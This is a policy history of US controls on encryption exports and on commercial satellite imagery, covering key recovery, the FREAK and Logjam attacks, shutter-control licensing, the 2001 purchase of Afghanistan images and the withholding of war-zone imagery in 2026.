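The Clinton administration tried a compromise called key recovery. From late 1996, companies could export strong encryption if somebody kept a spare key that authorised officials could obtain. Most computer companies rejected the scheme, as The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* reported. Civil liberties groups said the system would be only as reliable as the people holding the spare keys, and that repressive governments might use the keys to read dissidents' messages.

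Congress could not agree on an alternative. A bill to abolish most of the controls had more than 245 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. After briefings from the NSA and other agencies, the House Intelligence Committee rewrote it in September 1997 to ban the sale of encryption, even inside the United States, unless authorised officials could decrypt messages immediately. Neither version reached a vote of the full House before that Congress ended in 1998.

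### The January 2000 rules

The administration therefore relaxed the controls itself. In September 1998 it said it would allow strong encryption for banks, insurers and the health sector in about 45 countries. On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over encryption controls from the State Department in 1996, dropped the limit on key length for most exports. After one government review, a company could sell retail products such as browsers to almost any foreign customer. Programmers could post freely available source code on the internet without a review if they sent the government a copy or the web address.

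The government kept some controls. The new rules did not open sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Companies still needed a licence to sell specialised products to most foreign governments, although later in 2000 the United States dropped this requirement for the European Union and several other allies. Companies also had to report some sales. Although the government gave up most of its power to delay the spread of encryption, it kept much of its ability to find out how American products worked.

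By 2000 the government was losing in court, online shopping was growing, and anyone could read about the machine that had broken a 56-bit key. Foreign programmers could also offer stronger encryption than the rules let American firms export. It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. The controls had probably given the NSA several years before strong encryption spread, but by 2000 they could do little to delay it further.

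### FREAK and Logjam

Weak encryption outlasted the export rules because two computers must use the same encryption method to communicate securely. Netscape had designed SSL, later replaced by TLS, to protect traffic between browsers and websites. In the 1990s, an American website had to serve browsers with strong encryption at home and browsers with weak encryption abroad. SSL therefore let the browser and the website's server choose a method they both supported, including export-grade methods for foreign customers.

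The export rules also set a 512-bit limit on the longer keys that the two computers used to set up a connection. Mathematical shortcuts allow an attacker to break such a key without trying every possible value. When the rules changed, many software makers and website operators left the old methods in place so that old programs would still work.

In March 2015 researchers in France and Spain and at Microsoft announced an attack they called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could make a browser and a website use an export-grade key, even if both supported strong encryption. The researchers could then break the key in about seven and a half hours with $104 of rented computing. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted such keys.

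| Servers offering encrypted web pages | Share at risk on 3 March 2015 | Share about a week later |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular web addresses | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The sites at risk included those of the White House, the tax service and the NSA. Most of the vulnerable servers with trusted certificates seem to have belonged to a few companies that deliver web pages for others, which would explain why the first figure fell so quickly. Users were in danger only if their browser had a particular bug, which Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome had at first.

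The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in TLS itself. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that it worked against 8.4 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. After a week of preparation, their computers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Browser makers responded by rejecting short keys.

The 1990s rules had aimed for keys that only the NSA could break, but after two decades of better methods and faster computers, university researchers could break them too. Green concludes that deliberately weakened encryption is never worth it, which goes further than the evidence, because nobody outside the government can compare the damage with the intelligence gained. The export rules were also not the only cause, since FREAK required a programming mistake. But hardly anyone in the 1990s counted the danger that weak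 keys would pose later among the policy's drawbacks, and in 2015 it affected Americans as well as foreigners.

The export rules also affected software they had never covered. OpenSSL, one of the programs with the FREAK bug, was descended from SSLeay, which was written in Australia. SSLeay's first developers could have supported only strong encryption, but they also included the export-grade methods, presumably so that the program would work with the browsers Americans were allowed to sell abroad.

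## Government control of commercial satellite images, 1992 to 2020

A company that sells satellite images controls its camera after launch, so it can stop photographing a place or withhold the pictures. American software firms in the 1990s could not control encryption they had already sold. From 1994, the United States required its satellite companies to accept that the government could order them to stop taking or releasing images. But when American forces attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, the government paid a company for its images instead of ordering it to stop.

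### What a satellite can see

The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* defines spatial resolution as the size of the smallest object that stands out from other objects. The usual measure is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. Halving the number gives four times as many pixels for the same area. The table shows the effect for a 4.5 by 1.8 metre car and for a fighter aircraft that fits in a 15 by 10 metre rectangle.

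| Resolution (metres) | Ground covered by one pixel (square metres) | Pixels covering the car | Pixels covering the aircraft's rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 38 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 51 | 940 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 90 | 1,700 |

At a resolution of 10 metres, an analyst can find runways, main roads and large buildings, but a car is smaller than a single pixel. At 1 metre, cars become visible. Images of the World Trade Center site from the American satellite Ikonos, whose resolution was just under 1 metre, showed debris and emergency vehicles but not people. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can often tell a car from a small truck and identify a type of aircraft, but a standing person seen from above covers only a pixel or two. In 2001, American spy satellites had resolutions of close to 10 centimetres, according to Flight International.

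An image's military value depends on timing as well as sharpness. Ikonos could photograph the same place about once every three days, and ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud or in the dark. Radar satellites work in both conditions, which is one reason the Pentagon later worried about them most.

### How foreign sales changed American policy

The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in 1960. From 1972 it also ran civilian satellites, later named Landsat, whose first images had a resolution of about 80 metres. Congress tried to privatise Landsat in 1984, but a dispute over funding followed. In 1986 France launched the first SPOT satellite, and the French company Spot Image sold 10-metre images from it. Meanwhile, American officials refused to export advanced imaging satellites and discouraged American companies from selling their own high-quality images.

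The U.S. *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* returned Landsat to government control and set up a new licensing system for private satellites. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide on an application. A licensed company had to protect national security in its operations and offer any government, on reasonable terms, images of that government's own territory. The act left companies unsure what conditions they would face, and a backlog of applications built up while government departments argued about policy.

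President Clinton settled the policy in March 1994 with a directive, the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994). A memo recommending it warned that the American lead was eroding. Russia, France, China, Japan and the European Space Agency already had space industries, and Israel, India, South Africa, Canada and South Korea were developing satellite imaging. The directive therefore favoured applications for satellites whose capabilities were already available on the world market or soon would be. The State and Defense departments objected at the last minute, and the final text stated explicitly that a cabinet secretary who disagreed about interrupting a satellite's service could appeal to the president.

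The White House predicted that the industry's worldwide sales would grow from nearly $400 million to more than $2 billion by 2000, or up to $15 billion including digital maps that used the images. In January 2002 the Congressional Research Service estimated annual revenue at $300 million to $2 billion, depending on how much analysis and consulting was included. No owner of a commercial imaging satellite was making a profit. Aerial photography still had about 90 percent of the market, and the American satellite companies depended largely on federal purchases.

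### Shutter control in the licences

The 1994 directive made shutter control, the power to order a company to stop collecting or releasing images, a condition of every licence. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2000) set out the procedure in detail. (NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, handles these licences for the Commerce Department.)

1. The defence secretary could call for a restriction to protect national security, and the secretary of state could do so to protect foreign policy or meet international obligations. Neither could leave the decision to a subordinate.
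2. Unless the matter was too urgent, that secretary first consulted the commerce secretary.
3. The Commerce Department received a determination that described the interest at risk, and immediately told the company what to do.
4. A commerce secretary who disagreed still had to impose the restriction, but could ask the White House to review it. Officials were supposed to settle the matter within seven working days.

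Under the 1994 directive, the commerce secretary made the decision after consulting the others. The 2000 rule gave more power to the two departments most likely to want a restriction.

The rule set no maximum duration, but under it a restriction should cover the smallest area and last for the shortest period necessary. Officials also had to consider milder measures, such as delaying the images or narrowing the camera's field of view. During a restriction, the company had to sell the withheld images to the US government on request, so it might still earn some income from the area.

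So that the government could enforce such orders, companies had to control their satellites from the United States and be able to override commands from any ground station abroad. They could be fined up to $10,000 for each day of a violation. Companies could request a hearing about some licensing decisions, but not about restrictions imposed for national security or foreign policy reasons. In *Statement on Signing the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act*, Bush (1992) had already argued that the act did not open military and foreign affairs decisions to this kind of review.

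### The dispute over prior restraint

Prior restraint is when the government blocks publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in a 1931 case it had suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the location of troops in wartime.

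News organisations and some satellite companies argued that shutter control was prior restraint. Commenters on the draft of the 2000 rule complained that its grounds were too vague and said that a judge should approve any restriction first. "Foreign policy" was the vaguest ground. Christopher Simpson, who studied the media's use of satellite images at American University, said that it could cover fisheries or Chinese emissions (LaFleur, 2003, *Government, media focus on commercial satellite images*). Some critics wanted to require the government to show that a restriction would save lives. Defenders of shutter control thought that a risk to national security was enough, even if nobody could specify the danger in advance.

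NOAA replied that the 1992 act required licences to protect national security and foreign policy. It also said companies should be reassured because such decisions would be made "at the highest level" and would be as limited as possible. This partly answers the complaint about vagueness, but it does not explain why the government should be able to act without a judge. The act does not settle that question, because Congress can require a restriction that is unconstitutional.

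The government would have had a good case for withholding pictures of troops preparing to attack, a situation similar to the 1931 exception. A ban on images of a whole country to avoid diplomatic embarrassment would have been much harder to defend. A court might also have had to decide whether stopping a company from taking a picture is the same as stopping a newspaper from printing it. The Radio-Television News Directors Association promised to sue the first time the government used shutter control, but by the summer of 2003 that had not happened, so no court had ruled on it.

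### Buying the images of Afghanistan

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001. According to the Pentagon, a contract giving its National Imagery and Mapping Agency sole rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of the war zone took effect the same day. Ikonos's owner, Space Imaging, was the only American company selling satellite images that sharp. It had sold them to newspapers and broadcasters for $500 each, according to *U.S. military takes over satellite photos of Afghanistan* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2001).

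Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* gave the price as $1,912,500 a month. Space Imaging would have had to sell the media 3,825 pictures a month at $500 each to earn as much. UPI (2001) instead reported a price of $20 per square kilometre with a minimum of 10,000 square kilometres, which guaranteed the company only $200,000 a month. At that rate, $1,912,500 would have paid for about 96,000 square kilometres, or roughly 15 percent of Afghanistan. The agency refused to say how much it had paid in the first month, so it is unclear whether the $1,912,500 was a fixed fee or an estimate of the monthly bill.

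The pictures were useful to the armed forces. The intelligence expert Jeffrey Richelson told UPI that they gave the Pentagon about 15 percent more imagery. Because the pictures were unclassified, American officers could show them to new allies without revealing what secret satellites could do. Pilots could also practise missions on simulators built from them. But none of these uses required the Pentagon to keep the pictures from everyone else. A Pentagon spokeswoman said sole access was meant to help the military campaign succeed.

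Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called the contract "disguised censorship". In Nieman Reports, Simpson recounted a more serious allegation by Duncan Campbell of the Guardian newspaper, that the Pentagon had apparently decided on 10 October to buy the rights and then backdated the deal. News organisations had just tried to buy images of Daruta, where American bombs had reportedly killed many civilians. The Pentagon said it had hit nearby Taliban training camps. If Campbell was right, the timing suggests that the Pentagon wanted to avoid scrutiny as well as protect its troops, but Simpson's account does not prove this.

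France instead forbade Spot Image to sell its 10-metre images of Afghanistan to anyone but the French government. The only other source of recent, detailed civilian images that Nieman Reports could find was ImageSat, which was partly owned by Israel's state aircraft manufacturer. ImageSat's images were less sharp than Ikonos's, and it sold them about two weeks after taking them. So the American and French governments could shut off most of the supply by each dealing with a single company.

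Government controls could not remove pictures that people already had. The Pentagon released video of an air strike on what appeared to be military jets at Kabul airport. Tim Brown, an analyst at the research group GlobalSecurity.org, found an Ikonos image taken 18 months earlier that showed the aircraft in exactly the same positions. He concluded that they were derelict cargo planes.

The Pentagon renewed the contract in November, with the right to end it at any time, and said it would keep the images from the public until at least 5 January 2002. The contract lapsed in January, about three months after it began. Space Imaging then made the images available to other customers.

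### Why the Pentagon paid

An order would have required a cabinet secretary to identify the interest at risk, and it was supposed to cover as little territory as possible. It would also probably have led to a lawsuit. The contract avoided all of this. Companies are generally free to choose their customers, so the news organisations had no government ban to challenge. Ernest Miller, a legal commentator, argued that the purchase amounted to shutter control by a method outside the regulations. That seems a fair description of its effect on journalists, though a court might not have agreed.

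Governments had previously bought goods to keep them from an enemy. During the Second World War, the United States bought up tungsten, a metal used in weapons, to keep it from Nazi Germany. In 2001, however, most of the customers who lost access to satellite images were American and European news organisations.

Space Imaging had little reason to object to the restriction, because the contract paid it well. UPI described the company as "struggling", and the deal gave it a large customer in a market where nobody was making a profit. It could also resell the images once the exclusive period ended. Under a shutter control order, it could have sold the government only the images the government asked for. The company called the deal a sound business transaction.

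The Pentagon did not repeat the purchase when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. By then more companies and countries had high-resolution satellites. Mark Brender, a vice president at Space Imaging, told LaFleur that the government would have struggled to sign enough contracts to keep all the images off the market. He also saw little point in restricting a satellite that passed over every three days when 600 journalists were travelling with the troops. During the war, CBS broadcast satellite images of bomb damage in Baghdad within hours of obtaining them.

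The White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003), which President Bush authorised that April, replaced Clinton's directive. It kept shutter control but also directed federal agencies to rely more on commercial images. Their purchases gave the companies steadier income and a reason to avoid offending the government.

### The limit on images of Israel

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, which allowed American companies to collect or sell satellite images of Israel only if they were "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources. In practice the limit also covered the Palestinian territories. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR that the United States had no similar rule for images of its own territory (Michigan Public, 2023).

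The amendment was circular if read literally, because American companies were themselves commercial sources. The Commerce Department took "commercial sources" to mean foreign companies, and borrowed the test for foreign availability from export controls on other goods. Foreign images of Israel had to be "readily and consistently available", in sufficient quantities, before American firms could sell equally detailed ones. In 2000 the department promised to check availability at least once a year, but it kept the limit at 2 metres for more than two decades.

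By 2003 Israel, France, Japan and India had all launched high-resolution satellites. These launches do not prove that the department should have changed the limit then, because a satellite's owner may not have offered sharper pictures of Israel for sale even if the satellite could take them, and an Israeli company would have had obvious reasons not to. Still, a limit that stayed the same for so long probably did not follow the market closely.

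Archaeologists helped to change the limit on images of Israel. Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, who worked on a project to record endangered sites in the Middle East and North Africa, campaigned against it because it made their research harder. Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, reported that officials had announced a new limit of 0.4 metres on 25 June 2020. The Commerce Department's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel* confirmed the change in July, after the department found that foreign companies were selling images that sharp. American firms could now sell images with 25 times as many pixels for the same area, so a car that had covered two pixels would cover about 50.

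An Israeli Defence Ministry official warned that terrorist groups could use the sharper images to locate military and civilian targets, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). But the Commerce Department had found that foreign companies already sold comparable images, which such groups could buy (*Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery*, 2020). The limit may still have made sharp images less convenient to get, since free services such as Google Earth had also shown the area at 2 metres. The department also invited the public to send evidence if even sharper images came on the market.

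### The 2020 licensing rule

In May 2020 the Commerce Department applied a similar test to imaging satellites in general. According to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), there were no private imaging satellite systems when Congress passed the 1992 act. By 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 foreign governments and companies had launched or planned more than 250 others, and over 40 countries besides the United States had imaging satellites.

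The department had first proposed to sort satellites by their risk to national security. Companies complained that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. The final rule sorted them by whether customers could get comparable images elsewhere, which The Space Review called a surprising turn in the industry's favour.

| Tier | Where customers can already get comparable images | Main operating conditions |
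|---|---|---|
| 1 | From a source that the United States does not license, such as a foreign company | No shutter control |
| 2 | Only from American-licensed companies | Shutter control |
| 3 | Nowhere | Shutter control, plus possible temporary restrictions |

The limit on images of Israel still applied to all three tiers.

If an American company planned a satellite with a resolution of 1 metre and a foreign firm already sold similar images, the American satellite would normally go into tier 1. Officials had to compare the satellites' capabilities, including how sharp their images were, how often they could photograph the same place and how much ground they could cover. They had to judge the American satellite by what it could do rather than by what the company said it planned to do.

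Temporary restrictions on a tier 3 satellite normally last up to a year and can be extended twice, by a year each time. Any further extension needs a personal request from the defence secretary or the secretary of state. The restrictions are meant to give the armed forces time to adapt, for example by changing how they hide equipment, before foreign companies offer the same capability. The rule thus makes the government do more to protect its own secrets, whereas the old system relied on restricting the companies.

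The old approach limited American firms' commercial radar images to a resolution of 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 metres. NOAA argued that even if officials relaxed the limit every time a foreign company passed it, American firms could at best match their competitors. Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions on Remote Sensing Sats* (2020) reported that radar satellites able to track targets on the ground had been among the Pentagon's biggest concerns. The final rule nevertheless dropped the permanent limits on radar.

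The argument for exempting tier 1 from shutter control is that an adversary could buy much the same images abroad. This is convincing for a permanent limit, which gives foreign companies years to take the business, but less convincing for a restriction lasting a few days. An adversary might need time to find another supplier, and foreign governments might cooperate with the restriction. The rule's explanation says only that an order would be "less effective" when foreign images exist.

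The defence secretary and the secretary of state can contest a satellite's tier, including on security grounds. But once a satellite is in tier 1, the government cannot move it to a stricter tier unless the company requests a licence change that would put it in one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) still contained these provisions in August 2026.

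This could cause a problem in a situation like that of 2001. Suppose an American satellite is in tier 1 because one French company sells similar images, and France then forbids that company to sell any pictures of a war zone. An American order to withhold images would now be effective, because customers could not buy similar ones elsewhere. But the satellite would still be in tier 1, so the US government could not use shutter control. It would have to ask the American company to withhold its images, or pay for them.

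## The withholding of war-zone satellite images, 2022 to 2026

During its war with Iran in 2026, the US government asked American satellite companies to withhold their images of the Middle East. It did not order them to, and it did not buy up the supply, as it had done with images of Afghanistan in 2001. Planet Labs, a Californian company that many journalists relied on, agreed to the request. For about three months, it released new images of the region only case by case.

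American companies had held back pictures of wars before. In early 2022, their images of Russian columns in Ukraine had shown the public how much commercial satellites could reveal during a war. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Planet and its competitor Maxar, now called Vantor, limited or delayed images of that region, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies, which it did not name, to limit the distribution of images of its territory because it feared that Russia could exploit them.

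In 2025, when President Trump paused American aid and intelligence to Ukraine, the United States temporarily stopped Ukraine from using unclassified satellite images that the US government had bought. The government needed no power over the satellite companies to do this, because it was only withholding its own purchases.

The 2026 restrictions covered a larger area and lasted longer than any before them. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, nevertheless told CJR that the only difference in 2026 was that the public knew.

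### From a four-day delay to an indefinite one

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by attacking Israel and American bases in the Gulf states. Satellite images soon revealed things that the Pentagon had not announced. On 2 March, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack, CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. Other news organisations used satellite images to show that the United States had probably bombed an elementary school in Iran, killing 175 people, which the Pentagon at first disputed.

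Many of these images came from Planet, whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Customers normally got the pictures within hours. On 6 March Planet announced a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. The delay did not apply to Iran, and Planet did not say whether the government had asked for it, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Four days later, Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) quoted the company as saying it had consulted experts "inside and outside of government".

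On 4 April Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite image suppliers to withhold images of the region indefinitely. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Planet would hold back all such images taken since 9 March and expected to do so until the conflict ended. The company would still release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

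| Date in 2026 | Who restricted images | Restriction | The war at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet | Four-day delay for the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran | One week old |
| 10 March | Planet | 14-day delay, now including Iran | Fighting continued |
| 4 April | Planet | No general release of images taken since 9 March | Four days before a ceasefire |
| Early July | Planet | Some images available again | Days before American attacks resumed |
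| 13 July | European Union | 24-hour delay for an area of sea off Oman | About a week after they resumed |

The ceasefire lasted from 8 April to 8 July, according to Ars Technica's *European Union grants US request to restrict satellite images* (2026), so Planet's strictest limits applied mostly while there was little fighting. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images.

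Access was only partly restored. Planet released a picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, which accompanied Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). But Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) described reporters still struggling to cover Iran and Gaza in late August. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where satellite images help people assess the harm to civilians.

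### Why companies agreed to a request

The government never formally invoked shutter control, its power to order companies to withhold images. A request did not have to meet the legal conditions for an order, and it could cover satellites that the 2020 licensing rule had exempted from orders.

Planet's email to customers described the withholding as voluntary, but refusing could have been expensive. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to monitor wars, said in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) that pressure from the US government "carries a lot of weight" because it is these companies' biggest customer. Planet's defence and intelligence work, the fastest-growing part of its business, expanded by more than 50 percent in 2025. Even without a threat from officials, the company's managers would have seen what they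 might lose by refusing.

The Pentagon had paid Space Imaging well for exclusive rights in 2001, but in 2026 it apparently did not need to pay extra because it was already such an important customer. The companies bore the consequences of disappointing their other customers, including the insurers and commodity traders who buy Planet's pictures.

Planet may also have agreed with the policy. It introduced its first two delays a month before it announced the government's request, and said it wanted to protect allied soldiers and civilians. But officials could have asked for these delays privately, since Planet acknowledged talking to people in government before the second one.

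Planet had told customers that the government's request went to all suppliers, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Vantor said it had for years reserved the right to limit access during conflicts and was now doing so in parts of the Middle East. Its controls can restrict who may order new images or buy existing ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or that their adversaries are attacking.

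Both accounts could be true. Vantor works closely with the government, and officials may have seen no need to ask a company that was already restricting its images. When CJR asked, Vantor denied receiving any "explicit requests", which doesn't rule out an indirect one. Early in the war, Vantor released some pictures to the media, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but its one-off releases of images from the Gulf stopped within days. Journalists therefore had trouble getting new pictures of damaged American bases from either company, whether or not anyone had asked Vantor to withhold them.

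### The security case for a delay

An attacker can use satellite images to find a target and to see whether the attack succeeded. Even a short delay in releasing the images makes mobile targets harder to find. A warship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in a day, so a day-old picture gives only a rough idea of where it is. Parked aircraft can leave within hours.

There was a reasonable case for a 14-day delay on images, even for bases whose locations were well known. Iran needed new images to find out whether a missile had destroyed a hangar or a radar station, and the delay would slow that checking. If Iran could not tell, it might waste another missile on rubble or leave a working radar alone.

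CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, but this does not make the precaution unreasonable. Planet had many customers and could not easily tell where a picture would end up. Some space specialists thought that Iran could be getting commercial images through other adversaries of the United States, and Planet might learn that Iran had used one of its images only after an attack. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies criticised the indefinite restriction but agreed that adversaries should not be able to use commercial images for targeting.

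### What Iran could see anyway

Iran had other sources of satellite images. During the war it released images documenting more than a hundred successful strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Many of these strikes had not appeared in any public count.

The Washington Post used the Iranian pictures to make its own count, which it published in May. Its reporters worked out the location of 128 images released by Iranian state-affiliated media. They checked 109 of these against images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). They also compared them with the latest Planet images they could get. The before-and-after comparisons suggested that the Iranian pictures were genuine. A separate search of older Planet images found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian pictures did not show.

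The Post found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, including several radar systems that help warn of incoming attacks. The real total may have been higher, because the reporters relied largely on images that Iran chose to publish. Sentinel-2's sharpest images have a resolution of 10 metres, which is enough to confirm that a large building is gone but not to examine a damaged radar dish. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that newer Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed any doubt about whether the Iranian images were genuine.

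The Post's count shows that Iran could assess much of the damage without American companies, but not how quickly Iran got its pictures. An image that arrives a week after a strike is useful for propaganda and for planning another attack on a building, but not for hitting an aircraft that was on the runway that morning. Planet's daily pictures might therefore still have given Iran more recent images than it had.

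China and Russia could supply some of the missing images. Several news organisations reported that Iran was getting images from China and targeting data from Russia. On 8 May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite images. The Financial Times found that one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Another, MizarVision, had published images of American military activity during the war. In September SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Russian images were helping Iran attack American bases.

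The withholding probably did little to deprive Iran of intelligence, although it may have made that intelligence slower or less complete. It would have worked better if only American companies had had good satellites. In 2001, Space Imaging was nearly the only company that did.

Journalists also found substitutes, though with more difficulty. They could buy sharp images from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, or download Sentinel images for free. Reuters used Sentinel images to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's main oil terminal. The investigative group Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar data to map probable damage across Iran and the Gulf. Chris Osieck and his colleagues, for an article about Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, used weather-satellite data to model the smoke and matched it with videos on social media. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies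 step in to fill warzone gap* reported that European companies were picking up business that American firms had given up.

### What the indefinite restriction hid

Lair thought that a two-week delay dealt with the danger of the images being used for targeting, and he doubted that an indefinite delay added any protection. He guessed that officials wanted to avoid further embarrassment after the pictures of the school and of the base where American soldiers had died. Bill Greer, a former Maxar employee who co-founded Common Space, a non-profit satellite project, also suspected that the government wanted to restrict what Americans could see of the war.

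The dates partly support this view. On 4 April, pictures taken between 9 and 21 March were already 14 to 26 days old, so customers should have been able to get them under the earlier policy. Planet's new policy still withheld them. It stayed in force for most of a three-month ceasefire, when Iran had fewer immediate uses for new pictures.

The withholding may have had a military purpose, because a ceasefire gives both sides time to prepare, and the fighting did resume in July. Pictures taken over several weeks could have shown Iran which radars the Americans had replaced, or where they had moved their aircraft. This would justify withholding images of American bases and the forces around them, but it is a weaker reason for withholding pictures of an Iranian school.

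Officials did not publicly address the suspicion. The Pentagon told Reuters that it did not comment on intelligence matters. The National Security Council did not answer CJR's questions, and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Without an explanation from them, the embarrassing pictures are evidence of a motive but do not prove it.

A shorter delay would also have hindered independent reporting. Benjamin Strick, who investigates conflicts using public sources, said that independent evidence matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened. Planet's original four-day delay was already longer than that. Because people can use the same pictures to plan an attack or to check a government's claims, even a well-designed delay makes it easier for officials to mislead the public for a few days. But after two weeks, reporters could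 at least have checked what officials had told them.

### Europe's 24-hour delay

The European Union's Copernicus programme lets anyone download images from its Sentinel satellites for free. On 26 May American officials asked the EU to delay some of these images by 24 hours. The Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, agreed on 13 July. The rule covered Sentinel-1's radar images and Sentinel-2's optical ones. During most of 2023, Sentinel-1 images had taken less than three hours on average to appear, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*.

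Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) described the affected area as the Gulf region where strikes were taking place. The coordinates attached to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) outline a smaller area, about 100,000 square kilometres of open sea off Oman and Pakistan. Its nearest corner is roughly 400 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz. The United States was blockading Iran at the time, so the delay could have helped to protect American warships. The area contained no towns or bases, so the delay could not have hidden damage to them.

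This made the published European measure easier to defend than Planet's indefinite one. A one-day delay gives a ship time to move, and researchers still got the images afterwards. But the Council gave no end date and cited no case in which anyone had used Sentinel images against European or allied forces. InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the delay to the news site Euractiv and said the foreign ministers of all 27 member states had approved it.

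The EU then became less open about the policy. Two weeks after publishing the decision, it issued a correction declaring the decision null and void. But in late October Bellingcat reported that images of the Gulf of Oman were still arriving late, as were images of the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden, and the eastern Mediterranean and Israeli coast. Images of Gaza City and part of the West Bank had been more than 24 hours late since March.

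On 5 November the Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" to protect European interests, but would not confirm which places they covered, according to AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). A spokesperson said the EU kept such procedures secret unless the Council decided otherwise. The Commission did not say why the EU had withdrawn the July decision. The documents for a meeting of member states' ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Coreper II, 22 July 2026* (2026), include an item about the decision's "publication in the Official Journal". Perhaps the governments regretted publishing it and continued the delay without a public text.

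The American request in May cannot explain delays that began in March. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* had also reported an apparent restriction while the United States was accusing a Chinese company of helping the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, to target American warships. The EU may have wanted to protect ships off Gaza and Israel as well. Sentinel-2 images come in squares about 110 kilometres wide, so a delay meant for the sea could easily have included Gaza City and part of the West Bank. That motive would be more innocent than hiding the war in Gaza, but journalists there would have lost the same pictures.

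### Satellites of their own

The war gave the Gulf states a reason to want satellites that Washington could not restrict. The United Arab Emirates already had some. The Emirati company Space42 operates five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, which have been in full service since 9 June. Saudi Arabia had only two dedicated observation satellites, launched in 2018.

On 7 August Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan. Turkey's military satellites include one with a resolution of 0.7 metres, and Pakistan had launched five satellites in 16 months. Kelevitch argues that the agreement connected Saudi Arabia to two countries with working military imaging just as it was learning that others could cut off the images they supplied. But the announcement emphasised soldiers, nuclear weapons and oil money. Saudi Arabia also passed over the Emirates, which had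 better radar satellites and was much closer, apparently because of political rivalry. Access to images was probably one benefit of the agreement but may not have been an important reason for it.

These countries still rely on foreign suppliers. Space42 made its satellites with Iceye, a Finnish company, and has so far brought only their assembly and testing to the Emirates. European firms built Turkey's highest-resolution satellite, and China launched all of Pakistan's satellites. Kelevitch concludes that the Gulf states now depend on Finland, China and Turkey instead of the United States.

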